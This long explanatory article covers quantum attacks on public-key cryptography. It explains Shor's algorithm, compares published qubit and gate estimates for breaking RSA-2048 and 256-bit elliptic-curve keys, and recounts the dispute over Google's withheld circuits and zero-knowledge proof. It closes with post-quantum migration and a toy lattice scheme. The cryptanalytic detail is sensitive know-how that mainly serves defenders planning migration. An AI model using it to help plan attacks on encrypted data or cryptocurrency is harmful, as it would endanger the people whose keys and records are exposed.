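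Dividing the outcome by 256 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and an ordinary computer tries the denominator as the period. The outcomes 64 and 192 give the right answer, 4. The outcome 128 gives 2, which fails because 7² does not leave a remainder of 1, and the outcome 0 gives no usable period, so half the runs succeed and the operator repeats the others. With real keys, the period rarely divides evenly into the number of values the register can hold, so the peaks have some width and the ordinary computer has to look for the nearest simple fraction.

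Some choices of the number *a* fail even when the quantum step works. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues give the example of N = 77 in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). With *a* = 18 the period is 30, which yields the factors 7 and 11. With *a* = 15 the period is 5, which is odd, so the operator draws another number. At least half of all choices work.

Nearly all the work is in computing the powers. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, treat the work of the Fourier transform as negligible. They also use a variant by Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad that finds the sum of the two primes directly. For 15 the sum is 8, and the factors are the two solutions of x² − 8x + 15 = 0. The variant uses shorter exponents, so it needs fewer multiplications.

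### Elliptic curves fall to a smaller machine, and AES hardly suffers

Shor's method also works on elliptic curves because they too have a repeating pattern. The public key Q is a known point P added to itself k times, where k is the secret key. The quantum computer calculates aP + bQ for a superposition of all values of a and b. Raising a by k and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged, so finding this repeat reveals k.

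The best known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps, and an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to be as hard to break. Designers could therefore make elliptic-curve keys short, which helps a quantum attacker, because Shor's algorithm needs fewer qubits and gates to break a shorter key. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate the size of two circuits for breaking a 256-bit key. One needs up to 90 million Toffoli gates on 1,200 logical qubits, and the other needs up to 70 million on 1,450. A Toffoli gate, the basic step of arithmetic on a quantum computer, flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and each one uses up magic states.

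The best RSA-2048 design of 2025 uses 1,399 logical qubits, about as many as the elliptic-curve attack. The RSA key is longer, but attacking it takes little more than half a logical qubit per bit, compared with roughly 4.5 for an elliptic-curve key. The RSA attack also needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, 70 to 90 times as many as the elliptic-curve attack. Because the elliptic-curve attack has fewer gates, it runs for less time and has less time to accumulate errors, so each logical qubit can be built from fewer physical qubits. Babbush's team, mostly from Google, estimates that this attack would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits of a superconducting machine. At about 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, the version with fewer gates would take 18 minutes and the other 23.

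Half of that computation depends only on public constants, so the machine could do it in advance and finish the rest in 9 or 12 minutes once a key appeared. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, and the payer's public key is visible in the meantime, so a thief might have time to forge a competing payment. A machine whose error-correction cycle lasts 100 microseconds instead of one would need about 2.5 million physical qubits just to make magic states at the same rate, compared with 25,000 on the faster machine. Babbush and colleagues therefore expect that slow machines will at first threaten only keys that stay exposed for days.

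Other researchers have reduced only the number of logical qubits, which is a poor guide to the size of the machine. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher (2026), in *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves*, reduced it to 1,193, but their method needs 22 runs of about 540 billion Toffoli gates each. In total, that is more than 100,000 times as many gates as Google's 1,200-qubit version. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*, reached 1,333 logical qubits with a more conventional method.

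Published circuits soon improved on Google's numbers. Google had withheld its circuits, but by June *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had published circuits with nearly the same qubit counts for point addition, the step that an attack repeats many times. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) described an open project in which automated search cut such a circuit from 2,715 qubits and 3.96 million Toffoli gates to 1,151 qubits and 1.30 million gates. The final circuit's qubit count multiplied by its gate count is less than half of Google's equivalent. Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026) then reported a point addition on 893 qubits that stays within Google's gate limit. For a whole attack, the lowest published gate count is probably 24.9 million to 28.2 million Toffoli gates, on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits, from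 the company Initio Intelligence, whose work *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) lists among its references.

AES has no such repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to find. The best general attack is Grover's search, which needs about 1.4 × 10^19 steps, one after another, to find a 128-bit key. If a quantum computer could do each step in a microsecond, which is far faster than any error-corrected design allows, the search would take about 460,000 years. A hundred machines would finish only ten times sooner, and finishing in a year would take around 200 billion machines. Doubling the key to 256 bits multiplies the number of steps by 2^64. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* describes symmetric cryptography as "not affected".

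### From a billion qubits to under a million

A resource estimate gives the number of qubits, operations and hours a quantum computation would need. For RSA-2048, the usual starting point is Austin Fowler and colleagues' design in *Surface codes* (2012), which would need about a billion physical qubits and run for a little over a day.

By 2019, Gidney and Ekerå had cut this to 20 million qubits and eight hours, mainly with better arithmetic. Their circuit merges many multiplications into one by handling several bits of the exponent at a time and looking up a precomputed product in a table. This and other savings reduced the number of Toffoli gates from about 340 billion to 2.7 billion. Fewer gates need fewer magic states, so their layout has 28 magic-state factories, compared with about 1,200 in the 2012 design.

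Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, then brought the estimate below a million qubits, with a run time of under a week. He assumed exactly the same hardware as in 2019, and the saving came from three changes:

- **Approximate arithmetic with remainders.** Earlier designs needed working registers as long as the key. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to work with remainders modulo thousands of small primes. The number 99, for example, leaves 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17, and no other number below 221 leaves both. The circuit handles one small prime at a time and keeps only the leading bits of the running total, 33 of them in Gidney's version. The original method needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion.
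- **Denser storage.** Most of the logical qubits are idle at any moment. A second layer of error correction lets Gidney store each idle one in 430 physical qubits, while an active one takes 1,352.
- **Cheaper magic states.** Cultivation, the method that Google has since tried on its own hardware, shrinks the factories.

The 1,280 idle logical qubits need 550,400 physical qubits, the 131 active ones need 177,112, and the factories and workspace need 170,352. The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounds up to a million. An attack takes nine or ten runs of about 12 hours each. He calculates a total of 4.96 days and rounds it up to a week.

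Since then, researchers using the same hardware model have mostly reduced the running time. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) noticed that the circuit rereads the same bits of the exponent for every small prime, and let several primes share one reading. This cuts the gate count by about 30% compared with their version without sharing, but takes 47 more logical qubits. Their design still needs fewer than a million physical qubits and takes 2.7 days. Most of the apparent gain over Gidney comes from different accounting, since Gidney's own settings take 3.1 days under their model. With 3.2 million qubits, they can reduce the time to 16 hours. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a search driven by a language model to find circuits with even fewer gates, though Sharma and Lau found that the circuit with the fewest gates is not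 always the fastest on real hardware.

### Denser codes and other kinds of hardware

The surface code uses hundreds of physical qubits for each logical qubit. Newer quantum low-density parity-check codes encode many logical qubits in one block, but their error checks have to connect qubits that are far apart. In *The Physics of Quantum Information* (2022), the physicist John Preskill judged these codes unlikely to be useful "until much better quantum hardware is available", because they seemed to need much lower error rates than the surface code.

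Webster, Berent and colleagues (February 2026) estimate in *The Pinnacle Architecture* that, with such codes and the usual error rate of 0.1%, fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 key in about a month. This assumes the speed of superconducting qubits. If a cycle of error checks takes a millisecond, as it might with atoms, factoring the key in a month would require 9.5 million qubits.

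A month later, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), including Preskill, went further in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. Their design uses lasers to move neutral atoms during a computation, so that distant qubits can interact. One of their codes holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, not counting the atoms used to check for errors. The smallest machine has 9,739 atoms and, by the paper's formula, would take about 900 days to break one elliptic-curve key. With 11,961 atoms the time is about 264 days, and with 26,000 it could be 10 days. Faster versions depend on doing many operations in parallel, and Cain and colleagues call those estimates preliminary.

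The figure of 10,000 does not apply to RSA in practice. Sharma and Lau calculate that the middle-sized version of the atom machine would need more than 25 years to factor an RSA-2048 key. Cain and colleagues reduce this to 97 days, but with 102,000 atoms. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) proposes splitting the work among six linked modules instead.

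In October, Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for Alice & Bob, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 cat qubits and 3.14 days. As in the company's chemistry estimate, the saving comes from one type of error being rare. Breaking an elliptic-curve key would take about an hour but slightly more qubits. The elliptic-curve estimate is an upper limit, because they reused parts designed for the RSA attack.

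| Date | Source | Key | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | *Surface codes* | RSA-2048 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | flat grid, links between neighbours, 0.1% error, 1 µs cycle |
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | as in 2012, but slower control electronics |
| May 2025 | Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | same as 2019 |
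| February 2026 | Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | about a month | 0.1% error, 1 µs cycle, longer links |
| March 2026 | Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | flat grid, 0.1% error, 1 µs cycle |
| March 2026 | Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 11,961 or 26,000 | 264 or 10 days | movable neutral atoms, about 0.1% error, 1 ms cycle |
| March 2026 | Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | same atoms, with many gates in parallel |
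| October 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits, one error type at 0.05%, the other absent, 1 µs cycle |
| October 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | about 1 hour | same cat qubits |
| November 2026 | Sharma and Lau | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | 2.7 days | same as 2019 |

### Why the table is not one trend

The table's qubit estimates fall from a billion to about 20,000 in 14 years, but extending that trend to a few hundred by 2030 would be a mistake because the estimates are not all comparable. Those for 2019, May 2025 and November 2026 share the same hardware assumptions, and the 2012 estimate differs from them mainly in assuming control electronics that react 100 times faster. Among these four, the number of qubits fell fiftyfold by 2019 and about another twentyfold by 2025, and has hardly changed since. The table's lower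 numbers come from assuming a different machine or attacking an easier key. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) fits RSA and elliptic-curve estimates separately, though hardware assumptions vary within each series.

Qubit counts also leave out how long the machine must run, so multiplying qubits by days gives a fairer comparison. Gidney's design needs about 4.5 million qubit-days, Webster's about 3 million and the 102,000-atom machine nearly 10 million. By this measure the atom machine is worse than Gidney's design, although it uses about a tenth as many qubits. The cat-qubit design, at about 71,000 qubit-days, would be an advance if its hardware existed.

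Babbush and colleagues doubt the Pinnacle design because each qubit has to connect to ten others across a chip, and because nobody has an efficient decoder for its codes or enough simulations of how they perform. They think half a million qubits on an ordinary grid would probably be easier to build than 100,000 connected as Pinnacle requires. Google, where Babbush works, builds ordinary grids, so the criticism is partly a defence of its own approach, but the objections are specific and Webster's team has not yet built hardware that answers them. The estimates for atom-based machines assume a one-millisecond cycle, while a recent experiment took several milliseconds on a much smaller system. Laboratories have so far computed with only about 500 atoms.

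The gap between assumption and measurement is widest for cat qubits. The RSA attack requires each one to go about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than any experiment has recorded. If they went only an hour without a flip, an extra layer of error correction would raise the total to about 45,000 qubits, which would still be a small machine.

The conventional estimates also have gaps. Gidney assumes an error rate about a third of Willow's. By the rule of thumb for the surface code, reaching the same reliability at Willow's rate takes a code distance of 53 instead of 27, which means nearly four times as many physical qubits for each logical one. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney also assumes a perfect grid, although real chips have defective qubits. According to *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads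 at measured error rates* (2026), no published estimate reflects the spread of measured error rates in its result, so governments plan around a single number that mixes prediction with assumption.

Quantinuum's Helios already has an error rate below 0.1% on two-qubit operations, as conventional estimates assume, and Google's chips reach the assumed speed. But no machine does both, let alone with a million qubits. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) gives a sensible estimate for now, that a few hundred thousand to a few million physical qubits are needed, with cycle times that differ by a factor of up to 10,000 between types of hardware.

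### When such a machine might exist

Turning an estimate of the machine's size into a date requires a guess about how fast hardware will grow. Google's figure of 500,000 superconducting qubits is about 3,200 times the size of IBM's 156-qubit chip, or between 11 and 12 doublings. The machine would arrive around 2038 if the number of qubits doubled every year, or in 2032 if it doubled every six months. There is not yet enough history of hardware at useful error rates to say which pace is right.

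The best-known survey comes from the Global Risk Institute in Canada, which has asked experts since 2019 when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. In the 2024 survey, 32 experts gave broad probability ranges. Their average probability of this happening within ten years was 19% using the low end of each range and 34% using the high end. The survey predates Gidney's 2025 estimate and later work, so these odds are probably too low now.

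Other forecasts concern different events, which is one reason the dates are so far apart. DARPA's forecast for 2033 is for an industrially useful machine, and the 2050 to 2070 range from Proctor's team assumes no error correction. IBM's 2025 roadmap planned a machine called Starling for 2029 that would run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits, which is too few qubits for any attack in the table. Its successor, planned for 2033 or later, would run a billion gates on 2,000 logical qubits, which on paper is enough to break an elliptic-curve key.

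Gidney supports the draft US timetable, which would discourage vulnerable encryption after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He does so because he does not want security to depend on slow progress in quantum computing, "not because I expect sufficiently large quantum computers to exist by 2030".

The surveys have no track record yet, since their first ten-year forecasts fall due in 2029. Technical predictions are easier to check. Theoretical work overtook Preskill's 2022 caution about the denser codes in less than four years, though no hardware has yet tested the large versions. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Eighteen months later that is still true, and every estimate below 100,000 qubits has changed those assumptions. Forecasters who treated an estimate as a minimum have generally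 been wrong, while those who stated their assumptions have done better.

Attacking a real key with Shor's algorithm takes many millions of operations, far more than any machine can run without error correction. There will therefore be little visible progress until error correction works at scale, and progress could then look sudden. Doubters often point out that laboratories have used the algorithm only on tiny numbers such as 15, but for this reason that is weaker evidence than it sounds.

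Pappalardo and colleagues propose breaking a 512-bit version of Diffie–Hellman, an older public-key system, as a better milestone. Ordinary computers can already do this, so a demonstration would expose nothing new, but it would test every part of the RSA attack. Each run needs 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates, which is almost exactly the size IBM planned for Starling. A successful run would be a much clearer warning than an announcement of how many qubits a chip has.

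## Whether to publish improved attacks

Researchers who found a more efficient way to run Shor's algorithm used to publish everything, including the circuit, which is the full list of operations the machine performs. Nobody could misuse the circuit because no machine could run it. As the hardware has improved, some researchers have begun to reconsider. In December 2025 the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, predicted that people who estimate the resources needed to break real encryption would at some point stop publishing, to avoid helping adversaries, and added that "that point may have been passed already". Three months later Google published a new estimate but kept the circuits secret.

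### What Google released and what it withheld

On 31 March 2026, Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. The white paper by Babbush and colleagues gives upper limits on the logical qubits and gates needed, the hardware assumptions, and a long survey of the cryptocurrencies at risk. It leaves out the circuits for point addition, which an attack performs 28 times. Google instead posted a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the information behind it, and the software that produces and checks the proof.

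Babbush and colleagues argue that publishing a detailed blueprint could help criminals or hostile states, but that complete silence would also be dangerous, because people who overestimate how powerful a machine an attacker needs will put off replacing their encryption. They also wanted evidence behind the numbers, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and an unsupported alarm could itself do damage.

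Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, write that Google "engaged with the U.S. government" before the release, but they name no agency and do not say what officials asked for. They urge other research teams to adopt the same method. The white paper's authors include the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the second-largest cryptocurrency. Some authors own cryptocurrencies, including ones that already use quantum-resistant methods and might gain from the warning, but none was betting on a fall in price when the paper came out.

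Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he had found the improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it as usual, but for the first time he met objections, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. The concern was that if a capable machine arrived within a few years, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption in time. Gidney puts the chance of that at between 10% and 50%.

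### What the proof shows

A quantum computer would add points on a curve for many inputs in superposition, but the addition itself is ordinary arithmetic. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate the point-addition circuit on one input at a time, although it could not simulate the whole attack. Google's proof relies on this:

1. A program takes the secret circuit and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the circuit changes. Google published the hash.
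2. The program generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself. Google could not simply pick inputs on which a faulty circuit happens to work, because changing the circuit also changes the test.
3. The program simulates the circuit on every input, compares the results with the correct answers, and counts the qubits and gates.
4. If any answer is wrong or any count is above its stated limit, the program stops with an error. For the version with the fewest qubits, the limits are 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates.
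5. Another piece of software turns the record of the run into a short proof that the program finished without an error. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9024 chance, or about 2^-130, of passing all 9,024 tests. Shor's algorithm can tolerate an error rate of 1%, which makes the attack fail at most 1% of the time. Anyone can then work out how many gates the whole attack needs. Each addition also needs three table lookups of 65,536 gates each, which brings its total to about 2.9 million gates. The attack uses 28 additions, or about 81 million gates, which is below the 90 million limit Google announced.

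The proof doesn't cover the figures of 500,000 physical qubits and a running time of minutes, which depend on assumptions about hardware and error correction. It also doesn't show how far below the limits the real circuits are, and it is only as reliable as the program that does the checking.

That last condition soon mattered. On 2 April, Ivezic called the proof arguably stronger than traditional peer review for this type of claim, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a thread on the pqc-forum mailing list run by the US standards agency NIST. Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits forged one, as its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains. Google's program did not check that each operation in the circuit had a valid code number, and with certain invalid numbers it carried out a Toffoli gate without counting it. A second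 bug let one qubit be both input and output of the same gate, which resets the qubit to zero. Real quantum gates can't do that because they have to be reversible.

Google's original software accepted the forged proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google has since fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. The episode supports a narrower version of Ivezic's view. A zero-knowledge proof can replace a referee's judgement about the circuit, but somebody still has to examine the code. Trail of Bits could examine it only because Google had published its simulator with good instructions.

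### How the secret came out

At the start of June, two months after Google withheld its circuits, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* with full code. His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's limits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

Google's team had already published the main idea, for a different quantum algorithm, four months before the release. Point addition requires division, which circuits do with a version of Euclid's algorithm. Earlier designs kept several large numbers in memory throughout. The newer method runs the algorithm on two numbers, records the choice made at each step, and replays the record afterwards to get the result. Gidney had expected somebody to connect the two papers, and did not expect the method to stay secret for the rest of the year.

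He now thinks researchers should publish. Announcing that a result is being kept secret attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because they know it exists, and tells a violent attacker whom to threaten. Google's paper has already attracted people. It led directly to the contest described in *ECDSA.Fail*, in which more than 100 people and their AI agents had produced over 400 accepted improvements by late July. Drake helped to write both papers. A later entry needs 953,000 Toffoli gates on 1,321 qubits. In September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) presented another open circuit, with about 45% fewer gates than Google's low-gate limit. Comparisons with Google's circuits are rough, partly because the contest circuits treat one of the two points differently and partly because Google gave only limits.

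Bischoff concludes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google's secrecy backfired, and as a way of hiding the circuits it plainly did. But Gidney's discovery had gone unannounced for about ten months before March, and nobody else published it in that time. Complete silence seems to protect a method better than announcing a result and withholding how it was done. But continued silence would have left defenders planning for an attack that needed roughly ten times the resources of the real one.

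### Why cryptographers favour publication

Early in 2026, Aaronson wondered in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* whether researchers should still publish such work openly. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger told him that her field had debated this for decades and firmly favoured publishing, often after a 90-day delay, which moved him towards disclosure. In April he compared Google's release with the secrecy around nuclear fission, and cryptographers objected again. They said that publication perhaps should frighten people who still use vulnerable systems (Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*).

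Others reacted more cautiously. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, called the approach reasonable for a problem with no good precedent. The physicist Hengyun Zhou told Physics World that results like these need responsible handling, though he expected others to find similar constructions once they knew what was possible. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of websites, told Ostrovsky (2026) of *TIME* that "we'll need to speed up our efforts considerably". He had seen the estimate but not the circuits, so defenders can evidently act on the estimate alone.

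Publishing the circuits also lets outsiders find mistakes and judge how much more efficient the attack might become. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026) reported that some error-correction details behind the fastest estimates for the atom-based machine were vague, which made the estimates hard for outsiders to evaluate. Those estimates had no zero-knowledge proof that outsiders could check instead.

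### The comparison with software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the vendor privately, give it time to issue a fix, and then publish. Trail of Bits describes waiting another 30 days after the fix before releasing technical details, so that users have time to install it. An international standard covers the practice, and Google's bug-hunting team follows a version with strict deadlines.

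Disclosing a flaw after a short delay works when a vendor can repair its product in that time. Elliptic-curve cryptography has no single vendor, so thousands of organisations have to replace it separately. Google aims to finish its own replacement by 2029, and the US government plans to finish by 2035. Babbush and colleagues note that disclosure rules already allow longer delays for hardware flaws and for problems that need changes to technical standards, and conclude that withholding their circuits is consistent with existing practice.

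I find this only half convincing. Coordinated disclosure ends in publication, and Google gave no date for releasing the circuits. Waiting until everybody is safe would mean waiting forever, because about 1.7 million bitcoin are locked with exposed public keys, and most of the owners have probably lost the secret keys needed to move them. A fixed delay of a few months, used to warn the organisations slowest to change, would be closer to the software model.

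### What secrecy achieved in fission research

Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained nuclear fission in *Nature* in February 1939. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how little uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent the result to the British authorities instead of a journal. The physicist Leo Szilard had already tried to stop publication in 1939, but a rival group in Paris refused and published its neutron measurements. Voluntary restraint took hold in the United States only in 1940, when a committee of scientists began reviewing papers for the journals.

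Withholding fission research had mixed results. Enrico Fermi and Szilard kept quiet about measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got discouraging results and turned to heavy water, which was scarce, although historians disagree about how much this slowed them. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on fission had disappeared, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge work on a bomb.

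Google was in a weaker position than the physicists in 1940. The physicists hid a measurement and a calculation that showed whether a weapon was feasible. Shor's algorithm was already public, so Google hid only a more efficient way to run it. The war also helped the physicists persuade their colleagues to keep quiet, while Google had no influence over a researcher in Rennes.

### Would secrecy slow down someone with a large machine?

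No machine can run these circuits yet, so withholding them delays an attack only if they stay secret until one can. A commenter on Aaronson's blog objected that an organisation able to build such a computer would surely know how to program it. Aaronson replied that he was thinking of customers, such as a hacker who could not design a good circuit but might rent time on a machine and submit a published one disguised as a physics simulation.

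Published estimates give a rough idea of how long secrecy would delay a builder. Before Google's result, the fastest open design needed roughly twice as many logical qubits as Google's and about 200 million Toffoli gates, which would take about 50 minutes at Google's assumed speed. The smallest, from Chevignard's team, fitted on about 1,200 logical qubits, but by the team's own count it needs 22 runs of about 540 billion gates each, which would take more than five years at the same speed. Google's secret circuit would therefore have made a large difference to a builder whose machine had between about 1,200 and 2,400 logical qubits, but little to one with a bigger machine. On IBM's roadmap for 2029 to 2033, the number of logical qubits doubles in a little over a year at best. So even a perfectly kept secret would delay a builder by about a year, or less if its own experts found the method.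 Schrottenloher found it in two months, though he already knew that a better method existed.

Secrecy is more useful against a hacker with a cloud account, who may not have the skill to rediscover a method. But it would only work if other researchers also stayed silent for years, and researchers in this field have already shown that they won't.

### The rules that apply now

Few binding rules apply to a private company's discovery, so the decision to publish rests mostly on custom and persuasion. The US classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, such as research at intelligence agencies and their contractors. Under a 1985 directive, unclassified basic research with federal funding should normally stay open, although defence contracts can require officials to review a paper before publication. The government can also put a secrecy order on a patent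 application, but researchers can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Export rules can require a licence for sharing some know-how with foreign nationals. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since US law treats their design as secret from the moment anybody thinks of it.

AI companies tested the custom in November 2026. Anthropic's AI had found a quantum algorithm, too slow to be practical, that attacks some of the lattice problems on which leading quantum-resistant encryption relies. The company briefed many cryptographers before publishing. Aaronson writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that one of them posted a hash of the paper's title to show that he knew it, and that somebody else used AI models to guess titles until one matched. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts ten days of alarming rumours and argues that responsible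 communication sometimes means waiting.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) then told organisations to move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that separate, unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. Outsiders therefore have a warning but no estimate or proof, which is less than Google gave them in March. According to Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), the Trump administration asked a few leading AI companies in early December to pause work on breaking encryption, partly for fear that China would steal it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so.

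Google's quantum researchers are describing attacks openly again. *Quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography* (Khattar, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), dated 9 December, explains how to divide the elliptic-curve attack among several machines. Its co-authors include Gidney and Babbush. Finding a key would take about 21 seconds with 13 machines on a quantum network, or 37 on an ordinary one. That would raise the chance of hijacking a Bitcoin payment from about 61% to 96%, and make Ethereum payments vulnerable to hijacking for the first time.

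## Replacing vulnerable encryption before the machines arrive

Organisations can defend themselves against a codebreaking quantum computer before anybody builds one. The main defence is post-quantum cryptography (PQC), a family of methods that run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. However, installing it across a government or an economy takes many years, and an attacker can collect encrypted data before the machine exists and decrypt it later.

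### Recording traffic now to read it later

An eavesdropper who cannot read an encrypted message can still store it. If a capable quantum computer appears later, the eavesdropper can recover the key and read the old message. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Encrypting the message with AES does not prevent this, because the recording includes the public-key exchange that established the AES key.

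The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Public proof is scarce because collectors rarely disclose what they have stored, but the practice has precedents. The US Army began working on recorded Soviet telegrams in 1943, and in 1980 American codebreakers were still working on messages from the 1940s. NSA rules from 2009, leaked by Edward Snowden, let the agency keep encrypted communications for as long as they might be useful for codebreaking.

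Harvesting endangers some people much more than others. Most web connections now use a fresh key for each session, so an attacker has to break each one separately. At about 20 minutes per elliptic-curve key, the speed in Google's March estimate, one machine could decrypt roughly 25,000 recorded sessions a year. An intelligence agency would target diplomats and weapons makers before ordinary shoppers. Older connections are more exposed because a once-common setup relied on the server's single RSA key for every session, so breaking that key decrypts them all.

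Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the current encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the current encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable while they still need to be secret.

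Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 4, and the machine arrives in 10. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 14 years, 4 more than the hospital has. A record sent today is safe because it stops being sensitive just as the machine arrives. A record sent a year from now stays sensitive until year 11, so an attacker can read it during the last of those years. One sent on the final day of the migration is readable for its last four. Everything the hospital sends after today, until the migration ends, will be readable while it is still sensitive. A faster migration would expose fewer records, but the hospital would have to finish today to expose none.

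Secrets that must be kept longer are at greater risk. A machine that arrived in 2033 could expose any secret sent since 2008 that had to be kept for 25 years, and migrating to new encryption cannot protect what an adversary has already recorded.

Mosca's inequality treats z as a known number, but experts can offer only broad odds for it, so the hospital is deciding how much to spend on protection against an uncertain risk. It is also easy to underestimate y. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. If y is 10 years, even data that need only one year of secrecy are at risk unless the machine is more than 11 years away.

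### Why signatures can follow

Organisations can replace their digital signatures later than their encryption, as long as they finish before a quantum computer capable of forging them exists. A forged signature is useful only if somebody accepts it, so a machine built in 2035 cannot trick a server in 2026 into installing malicious software.

The main exception is hardware with a long life. Many chips check software updates against a public key fixed at the factory. If a lorry or a satellite with such a chip is still in service when a quantum computer can break the key, an attacker can sign malicious software that the chip will accept, and the owner cannot change the key. Protection against quantum attack therefore has to be in place when the equipment is bought. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) reports that the NSA drew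 attention to this hardware in December.

Old contracts and land records are another exception, because a forger could produce a document with a false date. Archives can prevent this by adding a post-quantum signature and a timestamp to their records while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

### How lattice encryption works

The leading post-quantum methods hide a secret in a set of equations that are all slightly wrong. In a toy version, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97.

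1. The receiver picks a secret pair of numbers, (4, 9), and some random pairs, including (12, 31) and (23, 81). Multiplying each pair by the secret and adding gives 12 × 4 + 31 × 9 = 327, which leaves 36, and 23 × 4 + 81 × 9 = 821, which leaves 45.
2. The receiver adds a small error to each result, here 1, and publishes the pairs with the results 37 and 46.
3. To send one bit, the sender adds a few of the published equations together. These two give the pair (35, 15) and the result 83. To send a 0, the sender transmits them as they are. To send a 1, the sender first adds 48, about half of 97, to the result, which becomes 131 and leaves 34.
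4. The receiver multiplies (35, 15) by the secret, which gives 275 and leaves 81, and subtracts this from the result. For a 0 the answer is 2, and for a 1 it is 50. The receiver reads anything near 0 as a 0 and anything near 48 as a 1, so the small errors do no harm.

Without the errors, anyone could find the secret from two equations with school algebra. But that algebra involves multiplying and subtracting equations, and with hundreds of unknowns this makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. An attacker can still break the toy version by trying all 9,409 possible secrets. The standard method in common use has 768 unknowns, takes remainders after division by 3,329 and uses errors between −2 and 2.

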